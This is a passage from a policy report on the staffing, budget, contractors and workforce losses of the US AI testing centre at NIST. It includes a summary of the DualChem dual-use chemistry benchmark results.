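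The computing estimate is more doubtful. IFP's 8 per cent comes to about $680,000 a year in a $10 million budget and $5.7 million in an $84 million one. UK AISI found that models look more capable with a larger computing allowance, which is a reason to expect a higher bill, particularly for long cyber tasks. The official request doesn't list computing separately, but it includes about $3.8 million, or 23 per cent of the increase, for equipment and for communications, utilities and similar charges, and some of that may well be for computing.

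This table shows how many people each budget would pay for if one of IFP's assumptions changed. The second column uses the average salary in NIST's request, and the third raises computing from 8 to 30 per cent of staff and overhead costs.

| Annual budget | IFP's rates | NIST's average salary | Computing at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 22 | 29 | 18 |
| $15 million | 33 | 44 | 28 |
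| $27 million | 59 | 79 | 50 |
| $84 million | 184 | 247 | 155 |

IFP may also have counted some overheads twice. The ratio of 1.8 leaves out contracts and grants but already covers NIST's internal running costs, and IFP then adds another 10 per cent for overheads. Without this addition, one person would cost about $415,000 and $84 million would pay for 203 people.

### The case for a smaller budget

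The cost depends more on how many tasks the centre takes on than on any of these rates. The $84 million estimate covers everything the Action Plan assigns to the centre, but the plan consists of recommendations, as IFP points out, and the centre has no legal duty to carry them all out. If it kept only the two workstreams that build and run evaluations, with one support worker for every six technical staff, the work would cost about $58 million at IFP's rates.

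Other agencies could do part of this work. IFP expects the centre to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. It also says much of the research on backdoors could happen outside government, and it assigns few people to general ability tests because companies already do these well. If other organisations took on half the work of building evaluations, the centre's cost would fall to about $39 million. Taxpayers would save less than the centre would, since the other agencies would also need money, although some already have the laboratories and scientists with security clearances.

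IFP also expects the centre to need most of its test-builders early and to move them to other work later. If so, Congress could provide a temporary sum for building tests and a smaller permanent budget. However, some mathematics benchmarks have stopped distinguishing between the strongest models, which suggests that the centre will have to rebuild its tests and will need many of the same people to do it.

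A further objection is that the centre might not be able to spend a large increase quickly. In 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI and committed $38 million of it, about three-quarters. It carried the rest forward and planned to commit $70 million in 2026. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show how much the centre left uncommitted, but they suggest that it would struggle to turn an eightfold increase in one year into staff and tests.

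The administration prepared its budget request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. A pending House bill would authorise $20 million a year, though its sponsor expects the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

IFP signed the April letter asking Congress for more money for NIST and the centre, so it is not a neutral party. But its lower estimate is within $1 million of the administration's request, and both are more than twice the current appropriation. The evidence for a budget of about $27 million is therefore fairly strong. A budget of $40 million to $60 million is reasonable for a centre that concentrates on testing, while $84 million makes sense only if the government wants this centre to do nearly everything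 in the Action Plan.

### A larger centre in a smaller NIST

The request would more than double the centre's budget and cut NIST's from $1,847 million to $854 million. Gates and Szakal's figures, in millions of dollars, show where the money would go.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Help for small manufacturers | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |
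| Manufacturing USA institutes | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Building upkeep | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| **Total** | **1,157.0** | **1,847.1** | **854.0** | **1,299.8** |

Two-thirds of the proposed cut comes from removing earmarks, the one-off projects that members of Congress added for 2026. NIST could not have spent this money on AI testing. NIST (2026) explained in a March presentation that its total budget rose by $690 million in 2026, but money for its own laboratory work fell by $13.25 million. Without the earmarks, the proposed cut for 2027 is 28 per cent, and more than half of that comes from ending the programme for small manufacturers.

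The laboratories would lose about 14 per cent. The centre's budget is part of this account, so the other laboratory work would lose almost 16 per cent. AI is the only research programme that would gain. Compared with the inflation-adjusted base, biotechnology would lose 35 per cent and quantum science 32 per cent. NIST would keep all 150 biotechnology posts and cut contracts, grants, supplies and equipment instead. The centre could still ask NIST's biologists for advice, but they would have much less money for laboratory work.

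The centre also depends on NIST's central offices, which handle hiring, contracts, computer systems, finance and buildings for the whole agency. It needs them to recruit a tester, sign a contract for cloud computing or fit out a secure room. Earlier budget requests gave "corporate services" their own category in the laboratory account. According to the House Science Committee, the 2027 request uses seven research and service programmes instead. The change makes a cut to corporate services harder to see.

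A smaller NIST could make these services more expensive or slower for the centre. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they cost $100 million a year and that each programme pays in proportion to its budget. If the laboratory account shrank from $844 million to $729 million and the total cost of the services stayed the same, a centre with a budget of $27 million would pay $3.7 million instead of $3.2 million, an increase of about the cost of one employee.

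If NIST cut the services instead, the centre could lose more through delays. For each month that all 34 new posts were vacant, it would lose nearly three person-years of work, enough for one or two thorough evaluations under the worked example's assumptions.

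## How governments hire, borrow and buy expertise

More money helps a testing team only if the team can find people who know how to do the work. A government can hire them, borrow them from another institution or pay an outside organisation for the results. The US centre does all three.

### The skills a testing team needs

Evaluations need at least four kinds of expertise: machine learning engineering, cyber operations, biology and chemistry, and measurement. Measurement scientists check whether a test measures what it is supposed to and how uncertain the score is. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 call for experts, asked for all four and mentioned computational and structural biologists.

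Headcount is a poor measure of this expertise because the specialists can't replace one another. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the centre has six small teams: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. At IFP's rates, $10 million pays for 22 people, which is fewer than four per team if they are spread evenly. If only one of them were a chemist and that person left, the centre could no longer judge chemistry answers itself, even though headcount would have fallen by less than 5 per cent.

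### Pay ceilings and the exceptions to them

Most federal professionals are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. A supplement for local living costs raises the salary, but the total cannot exceed $197,200 in 2026. FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* shows that in San Francisco, where the centre has an office, employees in the top grade reach this ceiling at the third step, so the remaining seven steps do not raise their pay.

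NIST has its own pay system, which uses broad bands instead of grades and ties pay rises to performance. This doesn't seem to have helped CAISI offer higher salaries. In December 2025 it advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200, and the upper figure was that year's General Schedule pay ceiling.

Several special authorities allow higher pay.

| Route | Highest basic pay in 2026 | Main limit |
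|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | Applies to most professional posts |
| Senior-level and scientific posts | $209,600 or $228,000 | The higher figure requires a certified appraisal system |
| Critical technical experts at NIST | The Vice President's official rate, about $290,000 | 15 people |
| Special authority at the Energy Department | $228,000 | 60 people, for up to three years each |

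The figures for senior-level and scientific posts come from OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*, which the government's personnel office publishes.

NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts offers the highest pay, but the limit of 15 hires covers the whole agency, which also works on quantum science, biotechnology and many other fields. The authority expires on 9 August 2027 unless Congress renews it, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §275*. The Energy Department's authority, set out in the U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel*, allows four times as many hires but has a lower pay limit.

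Two bills would change these rules. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would let the centre have up to 15 experts of its own at the same maximum rate. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A Senate bill would extend NIST's existing authority through 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

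The centre would need funding as well as permission to pay higher salaries. Raising 15 people's pay from $197,200 to $290,000 would cost about $1.4 million a year in salaries alone, or 14 per cent of the centre's current appropriation.

Even the highest government salary may be well below what a company would pay. Kratsios told Congress in July that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. Suppose a company offers an engineer $400,000 a year. By spending two years at the General Schedule ceiling instead, the engineer would give up $405,600 in salary. At a government salary of $290,000, the loss would still be $220,000, and company shares could make it much larger. Britain's institute competes for many of the same people under its own pay rules.

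### Other barriers to hiring

The centre employs only US citizens, and its staff work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The citizenship rule makes sense for classified work, but it also excludes foreign researchers living in the United States from working on unclassified evaluations, the centre's main responsibility. The San Francisco office helps recruitment because engineers can join without leaving the city where many AI companies are based.

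NIST can speed up hiring through direct-hire authority, which agencies may use for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. In a notice for a technical post on the frontier assessment team, NIST said it would not rate and rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. The appointment could last up to four years. The recruit might also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them was in the public interest. This is a considerable risk for somebody leaving a secure and better-paid job.

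None of these powers helps when a team has no vacancies. On 30 September 2026, the last day of the fiscal year, NIST updated its careers page to show that none of the centre's six teams was hiring. Nine months earlier, the centre had been recruiting in nearly every field it covers.

### Tours of duty

To deal with the pay gap, Kratsios wants to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods of government service after which they return to other work. He told the House Science Committee that the centre needed to become an organisation that could attract such people. Many engineers might accept lower pay for two years but not for a whole career. They would also bring recent experience, which matters because methods for getting the best performance from models change quickly.

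When staff on short tours leave, they take knowledge with them, and their replacements need training. If a team of 24 relied entirely on two-year tours, it would replace 12 people a year, or one a month. If each recruit needed three months to learn the centre's tests and security rules, the team would lose an eighth of its working time to training. Four-year appointments would halve that. With short tours, the team would also lose people who remember why it designed a test in a certain way, or which of last year's surprising results came from a broken tool.

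Tours therefore suit elicitation and red-teaming better than work that depends on continuity, such as maintaining a benchmark for several years. Testers on tours also have to look for their next job while they are still evaluating companies that might hire them.

### Borrowing staff

Federal agencies can lend employees to one another. In a "non-reimbursable detail", the lending agency keeps paying the employee's salary and the centre pays nothing. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can also borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations. These assignments last up to two years and can be extended for two more.

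The centre has other temporary arrangements. The December 2025 call offered guest researcher arrangements. The centre's applied systems team, which studies how people use AI in real work, takes part in the National Academies' research associateship programme. Another AI group at NIST has advertised a renewable one-year position for an associate researcher at $80,000. Associates work alongside NIST's staff but are not federal employees. That salary might suit an early-career academic but would hardly attract an experienced engineer from an AI company.

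Borrowing works best for rare knowledge that the centre needs only occasionally. A national laboratory chemist who already has a security clearance could review a set of answers in a few weeks, so the centre would not need to employ a weapons specialist all year. Borrowing is unreliable for larger needs. The lender has to manage without the person, may want them back early and will probably keep its best people during a crisis, when the centre most needs them. IFP calls staff loans "piecemeal" and says that they and the other stopgaps it lists could not sustain even the limited, $26 million version of the centre.

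Borrowed expertise may also stop being free. The Senate bill, in the text on govinfo, would require NIST to pay for expertise that the Energy Department or its national laboratories supply under the bill's testing programmes, unless the government waives the charge. The House bill would instead require a yearly report on the centre's shortages of skilled people, with recommendations on temporary assignments and fellowships. It would also allow staff exchanges with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that US law treats as adversaries.

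### What the centre gets from outside organisations

Some outside help is routine. MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* describes a search for companies that could quickly set up newly released open-weight models for the centre to test. This would spare the centre's engineers from running every large model themselves. NIST did not want the companies to keep test data, because they could leak the questions or use them in training.

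The centre also makes cooperative research and development agreements, under which a government laboratory and an outside partner work on a project together. The government can contribute staff, equipment and knowledge but cannot pay the partner. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced an agreement with a non-profit that writes software for working securely with data held by several organisations. The best-known agreement is with Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells training data and testing services. The government therefore did not pay Scale for its benchmark. Scale contributed its labour and gained publicity, experience and a closer relationship with a possible customer.

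### The DualChem benchmark

In February 2025 the centre, then the US AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator that could assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. The two organisations would develop tests together, and the announcement mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. AI developers could then have Scale run the tests and decide whether to share the results with the institute. Scale argued that this would spare governments from building their own testing infrastructure, which it called costly, slow and unlikely to keep up with demand.

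The first benchmark, on chemistry, appeared 20 months later, on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory work, including the design, synthesis and purification of molecules. Chemists wrote the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise by their wording. DualChem asks questions whose answers have both legitimate and dangerous uses, such as how to carry out a process that could produce either a useful material or a harmful one.

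Scale tested about 30 frontier models. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reported these results:

- The models answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 per cent.
- People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent on dual-use tasks without AI and 48 per cent with it.
- Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but still gave a substantive answer in most cases.
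- The models' ratings of how serious a risk was agreed only weakly with the ratings of human experts.

The second result is the most direct evidence of uplift, meaning the help a model adds to what a person could do alone. The participants' scores rose by half, but they had chemistry degrees, so the result does not show how much a complete beginner would gain. The assisted participants also scored about as well as the average model alone, which suggests they may often have copied the model's answer. Answering a question correctly is much easier than making a dangerous substance, since a laboratory procedure can fail for reasons that do not appear in a written answer.

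Many chemists have good reasons to ask such questions, and a model that refused them all would be of little use, so the high rate of answers does not by itself show that safeguards failed. The more worrying finding is that models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that she had expected them to.

Besides choosing the subject, the centre and other government experts helped decide what the benchmark should cover and how to classify its questions. Scale organised the question-writing and tested the models. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, and that Scale could "easily" build similar tests in other fields.

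This division of labour saves the centre a lot of work, since few government teams could write and review 600 chemistry questions while also testing new models. But the centre still needs a chemist to judge whether 67 per cent is alarming and which of the correct answers would help someone make a weapon, because neither can be judged from the models' names and average scores.

### Conflicts of interest

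Both tours of duty and outside contractors raise the problem of testers with ties to the companies they test. The argument has four premises:

1. Good testing requires recent knowledge of frontier models, and many of the people who have it acquired it at the companies that build them.
2. These people may own shares in a former employer, have friends there or hope to return. A contractor may have AI developers among its customers.
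3. Testing requires judgement, for example about which attacks to try, when to stop and how strongly to word a warning.
4. Outsiders usually cannot check these decisions, because much of the work is confidential.

A tester could therefore favour a company without anyone noticing, and an honest tester would find it hard to prove that they had been impartial.

The first premise is strongest for machine learning engineers, because virologists, intelligence officers and measurement scientists can learn their trade without working for an AI company. The centre has nevertheless looked to AI companies for its leadership. Collin Burns, who reportedly lost the director's post after four days, had come from Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The fourth premise could become stronger, because the House bill would exempt developers'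 information from public records requests and bar the centre from publishing it without their consent.

Scale sells both data for training AI models and tests for judging them. In June 2025, four months after the agreement with the government, Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought a non-voting stake of 49 per cent in Scale. These ties could tempt a contractor to be lenient. Its government business could have the opposite effect, since alarming results may persuade officials to order more tests. These incentives are a good reason for somebody else to check DualChem's results, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

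Governments in different countries can save money by sharing a contractor, but a flaw in its methods could then affect several governments' tests at once. Scale, for example, signed an agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025. In November 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) announced a test for Singapore's government. Proposals to license private auditors would have to address the same conflicts.

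### Ways to manage the conflicts

Recusal means that testers stay out of work they have an interest in. Federal criminal law already bars employees, with some exceptions, from official matters that affect their own finances. An agency can go further and keep former OpenAI employees away from OpenAI's models. But if two members of a four-person cyber team came from the same company, only the other two could test its next model. Recusal also does little about rivalry, since a former OpenAI engineer with shares in the company might benefit from a harsh report on Anthropic. A rule against testing competitors would address this, but it would leave that engineer with almost nothing to test.

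Disclosure is less burdensome. Recruits to the technical post described above had to file a financial report within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. Ethics officials can use these reports to decide who should test which model. Because the reports are confidential, they do less to reassure the public or a rival company.

Held-out tests, such as the centre's unpublished PortBench, make it harder for a company to prepare its model for the questions. Fenkell said Scale had held out DualChem's data for this purpose. Gray Swan, another private testing company, says in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that it also keeps its benchmark questions private. With an outside test, however, the government has to trust the contractor not to share the questions with its other customers. The government could reduce that risk by writing some questions itself and comparing the scores on the two sets.

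All these safeguards work better if the government has a core of permanent staff. These staff can rerun part of a contractor's test, notice when a former company employee has stopped an attack too early, and keep the secret questions when temporary colleagues leave. They don't have to outnumber the temporary staff, but they need enough technical skill to disagree with them. They also need regular contact with people from the companies to keep their knowledge current. The 34 permanent posts in the 2027 budget request could supply much of this core, although the request does not reserve any of them for checking outside work.

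## Workforce cuts at NIST and what they did to its work

NIST lost more than 700 people in 2025, about a fifth of the roughly 3,400 it employed that February, while the centre within it was looking for recruits. About a tenth of them were dismissed en masse. Most of the others resigned or retired, and NIST replaced few of them.

### How a government workforce shrinks

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 377,722 departures from 22 large agencies in 2025. The shares in this table come from GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026).

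| Route | How it works | Whom it tends to remove | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of probationary employees | The agency dismisses people in the first year or two of a post | Recent recruits and newly promoted managers | 1.8% |
| Deferred resignation | Staff agree to resign and stay on full pay until a later date | People near retirement or with good prospects elsewhere | 34.0% |
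| Early retirement | The agency lets staff retire sooner than usual during a reorganisation | Long-serving staff | 2.7% |
| Reduction in force | The agency abolishes posts | Staff in the chosen units, especially those with short service | 1.7% |
| Ordinary departure | Staff resign or retire without a special offer | Anyone, but especially people whom other employers want | 45.7% |
| Hiring freeze | The agency may not fill most vacancies | Nobody directly | none |

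The remaining 14 per cent were mostly other dismissals and temporary jobs that came to an end.

Probationary employees are the easiest to dismiss, so a government that wants quick cuts tends to start with them, whatever their skills. In a reduction in force, managers choose which posts to abolish, but who keeps a job depends largely on long-standing rules about tenure, veteran status, length of service and performance.

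Under the deferred resignation offer of January 2025, employees who agreed to leave by 30 September could go on paid leave until then. An agency might lose someone's work in February and still count them as staff in September. About 65 per cent of departures in 2025 came in the second half of the year. Agencies approved about 144,000 applications in the first half of 2025, but only about 129,000 people left under the programme, partly because agencies withdrew some approvals to avoid critical vacancies.

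A hiring freeze makes staff losses last longer, though it removes nobody itself. The federal freeze began in January 2025 and is now indefinite, with exemptions for fields including national security and public safety. Akram (2026) argued in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* that the freeze changed the government's expertise as well as its size.

Some departures counted as ordinary in 2025 may have been resignations by staff who feared dismissal, since personnel records put them in the same category as staff who left for better pay.

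### Why a new technical team is exposed

The AI Safety Institute, as the centre was then called, got its first appropriation in March 2024. Anyone who joined the government to work there after that had less than a year's service in February 2025. Dismissing every probationary employee would have cut NIST's workforce by about 15 per cent, but it could have removed nearly everyone at the institute except those with earlier government service. GZERO Media pointed out this danger at the time.

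Many of the government's AI experts were also recent hires. According to Lawfare, the Biden administration had hired 250 AI practitioners by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 AI and technology experts in the year from September 2024. Most of them would still have been on probation when the cuts began.

A team that relies on short tours of duty always has many new recruits. If everyone serves for two years and arrivals are evenly spaced, half the team is in its first year at any time, and with four-year appointments a quarter is. A presidential order of April 2025 increased the risk of recruits losing their jobs by requiring a certificate at the end of the trial period to keep them on.

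New staff can also be quicker to leave voluntarily. In another study, GAO examined probationary employees at agencies with health or safety missions. About 34 per cent of those at the Department of Energy left in 2025, compared with 19 per cent of all the department's employees. At the Department of Defense, both rates were about 14 per cent. Across the agencies studied, 79 per cent of the probationary employees who left did so voluntarily.

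The number of Commerce Department employees who had not completed their probation or similar service requirements fell by 41 per cent, from 8,010 in December 2024 to 4,691 in January 2026. The department's whole workforce fell by 15 per cent. The department therefore had far fewer new employees, but the 41 per cent drop does not measure dismissals, because some of the 8,010 completed their probation and stayed.

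### The predicted dismissals and the actual ones

On 19 February 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 probationary employees. Some had already received verbal notice, but some of Bloomberg's sources said officials had not yet settled on a final number. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) described the institute as "gutted", and Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for". Lawfare later gave the number as 497 and wrote that President Trump had announced the plan, although the original reports relied on anonymous sources.

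On Monday 3 March, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15 per cent of the predicted number. Of these, 42 worked in the offices carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Axios (2025) reported that none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) instead described the 42 as people NIST had hired under the Act, which also let it recruit scientists and engineers, so a few of them may have had technical skills. Both accounts place most of the losses in the semiconductor programme.

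It is unclear why the number fell from nearly 500 to 73. Democrats on the House Science Committee had written to the Commerce Department in late February to object, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025). A federal court in California had ruled that the government's personnel office had no authority to order such dismissals. Either might have made officials more cautious, but the timing alone does not prove it.

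Two federal courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate dismissed probationary employees, but higher courts suspended both orders. In September 2025 one of the two courts, in California, confirmed that the personnel office had exceeded its authority, and the government appealed. Some federal employees were dismissed and reinstated several times. It is not clear how many of the 73 people dismissed from NIST returned to work.

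The institute survived, and Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in May that it had narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting initiative. The February reports may still have hurt recruitment, since an engineer considering a move from an AI company to NIST that spring would have had good reason to doubt that the job would last.

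### The larger, slower loss

By January 2026, NIST had lost more than 700 positions in a year, Kevin Stine, who directs its Information Technology Laboratory, told an advisory board, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). That is about ten times the number of people NIST dismissed in March 2025. Stine's laboratory had lost about 89 employees and had 289 left.

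Few of the 700 left through the programmes that attracted most attention. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, found in official personnel data that only about 80 had taken deferred resignation and none had left through a reduction in force. Apart from these 80 and the 73 who were dismissed, about 550 people, more than three-quarters of the total, must have left in other ways, such as resignation, retirement or the end of a temporary appointment. Zhang warned that the data might not yet include everyone who had accepted deferred resignation, so the true number could be higher than 80.

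NIST's losses were well above the government average.

| Workforce | Period | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| 22 large agencies | December 2024 to January 2026 | 11.3% |
| Commerce Department | December 2024 to January 2026 | 14.7% |
| NIST | 2025 | 17% |
| NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Year to January 2026 | about 24% |
| NIST's Computer Security Division | February to spring 2025 | more than 20% |

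The first three rows give net declines, after hiring. The laboratory's figure assumes that it hired nobody and so started with 378 people, but a few recruits would change the percentage only slightly. NIST's net decline of 17 per cent is a little smaller than the one-fifth above because the agency hired some people and estimates of its original size differ.

The freeze appears to have prevented most replacements. Between late June 2025 and early January 2026 the Commerce Department hired 2,747 people. Its three largest agencies (the Census Bureau, the Patent and Trademark Office and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration) hired 2,649 of them, according to GAO's tables. The rest of the department, including NIST, hired 98 people and lost 799. The tables do not give a separate figure for NIST, but even if it had hired all 98, it would have replaced only about one in seven of the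 people it lost during the year.

Some of those who left were leaders whom NIST would have found hard to replace even without a hiring freeze. The Computer Security Division, part of Stine's laboratory, works on cryptography, access control, cloud security and risk management, and runs the national database of software vulnerabilities. In February 2025 it had 95 federal employees, more than any other NIST division, and 65 contractors and guest researchers. By spring it had lost more than 20 per cent of its federal employees through deferred resignation, early retirement and buyouts, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

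The division's chief, Matthew Scholl, who had joined NIST in 2004, left on 30 April. Tim Hall, who led the security testing, validation and measurement group, and David Ferraiolo, who led the secure systems and applications group, also left, along with about ten others in the same round. The cryptography team lost only one person and remained "very solid", according to one of Cybersecurity Dive's sources.

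Some of NIST's most experienced staff took the voluntary offers to leave, whereas dismissing probationary staff would have removed mostly new people. A testing team that lost its senior staff this way would also lose their contacts in other agencies and their memory of past tests.

### What happened to encryption checks and security guidance

NIST's encryption checks provide the best evidence of how the losses affected its work. Federal agencies need to know that the encryption in the products they buy meets the government's standard. Private laboratories test each product, and staff at NIST and its Canadian partner then review the results. For years NIST gave much of this review to junior employees, who read hundreds of pages of technical documents, some in files that could not be searched.

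At the January 2026 meeting, the programme's manager, David Hawes, said the last 30 validations had taken 348 days on average, but the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. He said the progress had come "in spite of the loss" and that the queue would be much shorter if the people who left recently had stayed.

The backlog was no worse after the losses than in 2020, but by Hawes's account the losses slowed an improvement that was already under way. His judgement carries weight because he runs the programme, but he did not estimate how many days the departures had added. An average from before the cuts would help show their effect, although new software and changes in demand also affect the queue.

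The automated part of this work did well. Around the time of the cuts, NIST reported using automated tests to validate 1,598 cryptographic algorithm implementations, including 170 implementations of new algorithms that should resist attack by quantum computers. These tests check whether software gives the right answers to a large set of known problems, so they need little staff time once they are built. Reviewing a whole product still requires people. Hawes hoped automation would eventually cut the review to days, but suggested this could be difficult with the staff he had.

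There is less evidence about how the cuts affected written security guidance. When the division's leaders left, Nick Reese, who had worked on AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, predicted "a significant reduction" in the NIST research that companies use. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened. Stine said the constraints had forced NIST to focus on fewer priorities, chiefly emerging technologies and the administration's own aims, but he did not say which work it had reduced or dropped. Counting NIST's publications might not reveal a loss, because a shorter or later document still counts as one.

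The backlog in NIST's vulnerability database is also weak evidence of the cuts' effects. In a letter to Secretary Lutnick, members of the House raised it alongside their concerns about staffing, but Cybersecurity Dive noted that NIST had been trying to clear it for years. Losing staff may well have slowed that work, although it did not create the backlog.

Auditors found a clearer effect at another security agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported GAO's finding that the agency had reduced its oversight of nuclear material after losing staff. The agency is part of the Energy Department, which sits on the US centre's national security task force. Most staff at the nuclear weapons laboratories are contractors, however, so a loss of federal overseers need not reduce the number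 of scientists who can help with AI tests.

### What is known about the US centre itself

There is no public count of how many people have left the centre since January 2025, and the government's published figures help little. GAO lists separate figures only for parts of a department with more than 10,000 employees, and it withholds figures for any group of ten or fewer to protect privacy. The personnel data that Zhang used cover NIST as a whole, and losing half of a centre with a few dozen employees would change that total by less than one per cent.

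In July 2026, Transformer wrote that the centre was still testing frontier models and that many people thought it had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. But in November, an AP story carried by ABC News said that the centre "has experienced departures", without saying how many or when. The centre has also changed directors several times. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's officials, which could have meant a further loss of senior staff.

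The centre also continued to produce evaluations. It published its first DeepSeek report about seven months after the March 2025 dismissals, and by NIST's count it had produced more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The centre's work did not collapse completely, as some people had expected it to, but this output doesn't show how much more a fully staffed centre would have done.

Even a few departures would matter to the centre. As a rough estimate, if it had 22 employees, the number its appropriation pays for at IFP's rates, and lost people at the same rate as NIST, it would lose about four. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, four people supply 88 person-weeks of model testing a year, enough for about two thorough evaluations.

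### Losses through shared lawyers, buyers and security experts

Staff losses can affect the centre directly, when its own people leave, or indirectly, when people leave other parts of NIST whose work it depends on. The evidence is stronger for losses elsewhere in NIST than for losses at the centre, but no published figures show how much those losses elsewhere have delayed AI tests.

NIST's central offices handle the centre's legal work, contracts and hiring. Zhang found that federal science agencies lost more people in administration, programme management and analysis than in any other kind of work. The Commerce Department's figures fit this pattern. The department lost 1,028 employees in "administrative" occupations in the second half of 2025 and hired 68. This federal category includes contract, personnel and security specialists but not secretaries and similar staff, who count as clerical.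 NIST's share of the 1,028 is unknown.

The March 2025 dismissals may have affected these services too. If Axios was right that none of the 73 were technical staff, the 31 who worked outside the CHIPS offices were presumably administrators and other support staff. Losing them could still have delayed scientists' work, for example by slowing contract approvals.

Support offices can slow down sharply after a small loss of staff. Suppose five lawyers handle all of NIST's research agreements and each is busy 80 per cent of the time. If one leaves, the same work takes up all of the other four's time, and any urgent request has to wait or delay something else. If a developer offered 30 days of early access and the lawyers needed 15 of them to settle the terms, the testers would have half the time. An evaluation of 40 person-weeks would then need almost 19 people instead of nine or ten.

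The cuts also affect the quality of the tests indirectly. When the Commerce Department reformed the institute in June 2025, NIST said the centre would work regularly with the AI programmes in the Information Technology Laboratory, which has since lost about a quarter of its staff. The centre's cyber testers might also have asked Scholl's division for a second opinion on whether an attack was realistic or how serious a flaw was. With fewer people to ask, they have to do more of this checking themselves or publish with less of it. The cryptographers are probably less affected, since their team stayed nearly intact.

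### The administration's case for the cuts

DOGE's stated aim was to reduce fraud, waste and abuse in federal spending. At NIST, the argument for fewer staff is most convincing for the semiconductor offices. The government had awarded most of the chip subsidies by the end of 2024, so it needed fewer people to choose recipients. But it had not yet paid out most of the money, so the department kept some of the staff. Even so, 60 of one CHIPS office's 140 employees left within about a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025), which cited Reuters.

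Supporters of the cuts can also cite the encryption programme, whose backlog was much shorter after the staff losses than in 2020, and Stine's account of clearer priorities. Reading long documents by hand was a poor use of technical staff's time if software could do part of it. Most employees also left by choice, which is less harsh than a mass dismissal and reduces the legal risk.

But managers have little say over which skills they lose when departures are voluntary. In its 2026 budget proposal, the administration objected to NIST's environmental research grants, which it said advanced a "radical climate agenda", an objection that does not justify losing the heads of a computer security division. The government also lost more people than it had expected. The personnel office's director had projected about 300,000 departures for the year, according to Columbia Gorge News, and the 22 agencies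 GAO examined had nearly 378,000.

The savings are also uncertain. At the average salary in NIST's plan for the centre's new posts, 700 employees would cost about $100 million a year in pay. Congress cut funding for NIST's own laboratory work by only about $13 million in fiscal 2026. Taxpayers may therefore have saved much less than the pay of those who left, although some of them, including the CHIPS staff, were paid from other budgets. NIST could spend part of the difference on contractors or software, but a contractor cannot take every decision that a federal lawyer or contracting officer can.

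The cuts would have been easier to defend if the government had first identified the work it wanted to protect and the people that work depended on. It partly did this through exemptions from the freeze, and the centre was recruiting in December 2025, presumably under one of them. But exempting AI testers does little for the contract specialists and lawyers they rely on unless those posts are exempt too.

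## Changes of mandate, leadership and reporting line at the US centre

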